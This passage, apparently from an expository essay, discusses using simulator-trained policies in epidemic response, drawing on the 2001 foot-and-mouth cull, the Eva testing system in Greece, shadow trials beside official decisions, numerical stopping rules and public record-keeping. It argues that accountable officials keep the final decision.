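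In *Using Bandit Algorithms to Maximize SARS-CoV-2 Case-Finding*, Rayo, Faulkner and colleagues (2023) also studied whether bandit algorithms could feasibly be used to decide where to look for cases. Policies trained in epidemic simulators have no comparable record of use. *Empowering Epidemic Response* covers 19 papers and describes only one system, Eva, as deployed. All 13 studies reviewed by Bolshov and Chumachenko were done in simulation. Neither review documents a government acting on a simulator-trained policy's recommendations. Both searched only academic databases, the first up to July 2025 and the second up to December 2025, so they would miss unpublished or later uses.

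### The 2001 foot-and-mouth cull

Governments have, however, acted on epidemic models that did not use reinforcement learning, and the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic in British livestock shows how hard it can be to judge the result. According to Thrusfield's *Veterinary epidemiology in disease-control policy-making*, there were 2,026 outbreaks, and the infection had spread widely through sheep markets before anyone identified the first case.

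A team at Imperial College London used a model of spread between farms to compare ways of controlling the epidemic. The results favoured slaughtering sick animals within 24 hours and then culling livestock in a ring around the infected site, according to The Scientist's *Mathematical predictions for foot and mouth disease* that April. The government adopted a "contiguous cull" of susceptible animals on all premises next to infected ones. *Modeling disease spread* (Kahn, 2009) attributes this policy to an ad hoc group of modellers and says that it killed nearly six million animals.

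Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor (2006), in *Use and abuse of mathematical models*, strongly criticise the culling policy, which they say "unvalidated predictive models" drove. They report that about ten million animals died in the epidemic and its control. Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues, in *Destructive tension*, argue that traditional methods had already brought the spread under control seven days before the contiguous cull began.

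If they are right, a model that attributes the later decline to the cull will greatly overestimate the cull's effect. Suppose traditional measures had already lowered Rt to 0.8 and the cull lowered it further to 0.7, removing 12.5 per cent of the remaining transmission. A modeller who believed that Rt would otherwise have been 1.5 could fit the same falling curve but would conclude that the cull removed 53 per cent.

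Tildesley, Deardon and colleagues (2008) note in *Accuracy of models for the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic* that claims for the models' success generally rested on fairly coarse comparisons across space and time. They therefore compared predictions with data for individual farms, which tests in much more detail whether a model predicts where infection spreads. A model that passes this test may still be wrong about how many farms would have been infected without the cull.

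A government can collect better evidence during an outbreak. Before starting a drastic measure, it can update the forecast with the latest data and check whether existing measures have already brought Rt below 1. If the measure still seems necessary and a short delay is safe, the government can start it a few days earlier in some randomly chosen areas than in others. This matters most for a cull because, unlike a school closure, it cannot be reversed.

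### Running a policy beside human decisions

A health agency can learn a lot about a policy from a trial run before acting on its advice. The policy receives the real reports as they arrive and recommends an action every week, while officials decide as usual. Ideally, officials don't see the recommendations, so that the two sets of decisions stay independent.

Bolshov and Chumachenko call for testing decision-support tools during live outbreaks, in collaboration with epidemiologists and health agencies. A trial run is the safest way to begin. It can reveal practical faults that don't appear in a simulator, such as missing data, a late laboratory feed, or advice that changes every week. It also tests the policy's forecasts if the agency records one for the measures officials choose as well as for those the policy recommends.

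A trial run in which officials still make the decisions can't show what would have happened if they had followed the policy when they disagreed with it. If the policy and the officials agree in 16 weeks out of 20, whether the policy would have done better depends on the other four, and in those weeks the agency sees only the results of the officials' choices.

The officials' decisions can also hide the policy's mistakes. Suppose the policy would not recommend a lockdown until week six, but the officials impose one in week three. Infections then fall, and by week six the policy may sensibly recommend no lockdown. The policy is never tested on the larger epidemic that its delay would have caused. For each disagreement, a reviewer should therefore simulate several weeks under both choices, in more than one simulator.

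### Numerical stopping rules

Before an outbreak, a government should set rules for when to stop following a policy's recommendations, because officials who have defended the policy in public may find reasons to keep using it for longer.

A model can be checked during an outbreak by comparing each week's reports with its forecast range, but a single miss is weak evidence that the model is wrong. If misses are independent, even a perfect model has about a 74 per cent chance of at least one week outside its 95 per cent range in half a year. Requiring two misses in a row lowers the chance of a false alarm to about 6 per cent.

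Waiting for another forecast miss also takes time. The agent described earlier predicts that infections will stay flat at the 60 per cent level, when Rt is really 1.4. Suppose its forecast range is 20 per cent either side of the predicted number, and reports arrive ten days late.

| Week | Reported cases relative to forecast | Day the week's reports are complete | Infections by that day relative to the start |
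|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 17 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 24 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 31 | 4.2 |

Week 1 is just inside the range, so a rule that requires two weeks outside it triggers the fallback on day 31, when infections have risen more than fourfold. The fallback would start a week earlier if any single week more than 50 per cent above the forecast could also trigger it.

The fallback has to be strong enough to reverse the growth quickly. With an R0 of 3.5, a measure that removes 75 per cent of transmission takes about 43 days to halve infections, while one that removes 85 per cent takes about ten. The government also needs evidence from outside the simulator that the fallback works, because it has just stopped trusting the simulator.

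The thresholds below are examples, and each agency would have to set its own from its tests and its hospital capacity.

| What to monitor | Example of a threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Cases against the forecast | Above the 95% range two weeks running, or more than 50% above the forecast once | Use the fallback |
| Estimated R0 | Top of the range exceeds the value at which the policy failed its tests | Use the fallback and retest |
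| Reporting delay | Within two days of the longest delay the policy tolerated in tests | Use the fallback until reports speed up |
| Intensive-care use | A third of capacity if infections double weekly, 60% if they double every 15 days | Impose the strictest measure |
| Missing processes | Evidence of a new variant or of fading immunity that the tests left out | Suspend the policy until it passes new tests |

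The intensive-care thresholds allow for the 11-day lag in Arango and Pelov's model. If infections were doubling weekly before the lockdown, patient numbers could triple during that lag.

Case counts well below the forecast also show that the model is wrong, but they justify a review rather than a sudden change of policy. Restrictions may be stricter than necessary, or testing may have broken down. Testing a random sample of people can distinguish the two before anyone relaxes the restrictions.

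### Human authority and published records

In Greece, Eva allocated tests automatically within limits set by the health authorities, but it only suggested which countries' travellers should need a negative test before arrival. Officials made the final choice. Bastani and colleagues estimate that this requirement cut non-essential travel from a country by about 39 per cent. They found it hard to get officials to say in advance how much lost travel they would accept to prevent an infection, and the officials wanted room to consider other factors.

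A lockdown affects far more people, so the case for leaving the final decision to accountable officials is even stronger. Bolshov and Chumachenko likewise argue that agents should be "transparent decision-support tools rather than autonomous enforcers". Officials need to understand the advice to decide well. Eva's designers met the Greek expert committee twice a week and had to explain why the system used tests on groups with only moderate estimated risk. They chose a simple risk score, which combined a group's estimated infection rate with the uncertainty of that estimate, partly because it was easier to explain.

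When officials overrule a policy, the program has to record what they did instead. Suppose the program recommends a 75 per cent cut and officials choose 60 per cent, after which infections stay level. The correct estimate of R0 is 2.5. If the program uses the 75 per cent figure in its calculation, it will estimate 4.0 and recommend needlessly strict measures from then on.

Bolshov and Chumachenko conclude that the field still needs common reporting standards and shared test environments. For a policy in live use, a useful public record would include:

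- the version of the policy and simulator used each week, with the parameter estimates and their ranges;
- the data as they stood on the day of the decision, before later corrections;
- the recommended action, the action taken, and the reason for any difference;
- the forecast, with the time it was made;
- the stopping rules, and every occasion on which one was triggered.

Keeping the original data matters because health agencies revise their counts, and rerunning a policy on the corrected figures would make it look better than it was.

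Privacy limits what an agency can publish, but Eva's designers released their code and a data set. The data set gives total arrivals and test results for two-day periods, by country and point of entry. The detailed records remain with the Greek government under data-protection law. A lockdown policy needs fewer personal details than Eva did, since most of its inputs are already totals for a district or country.
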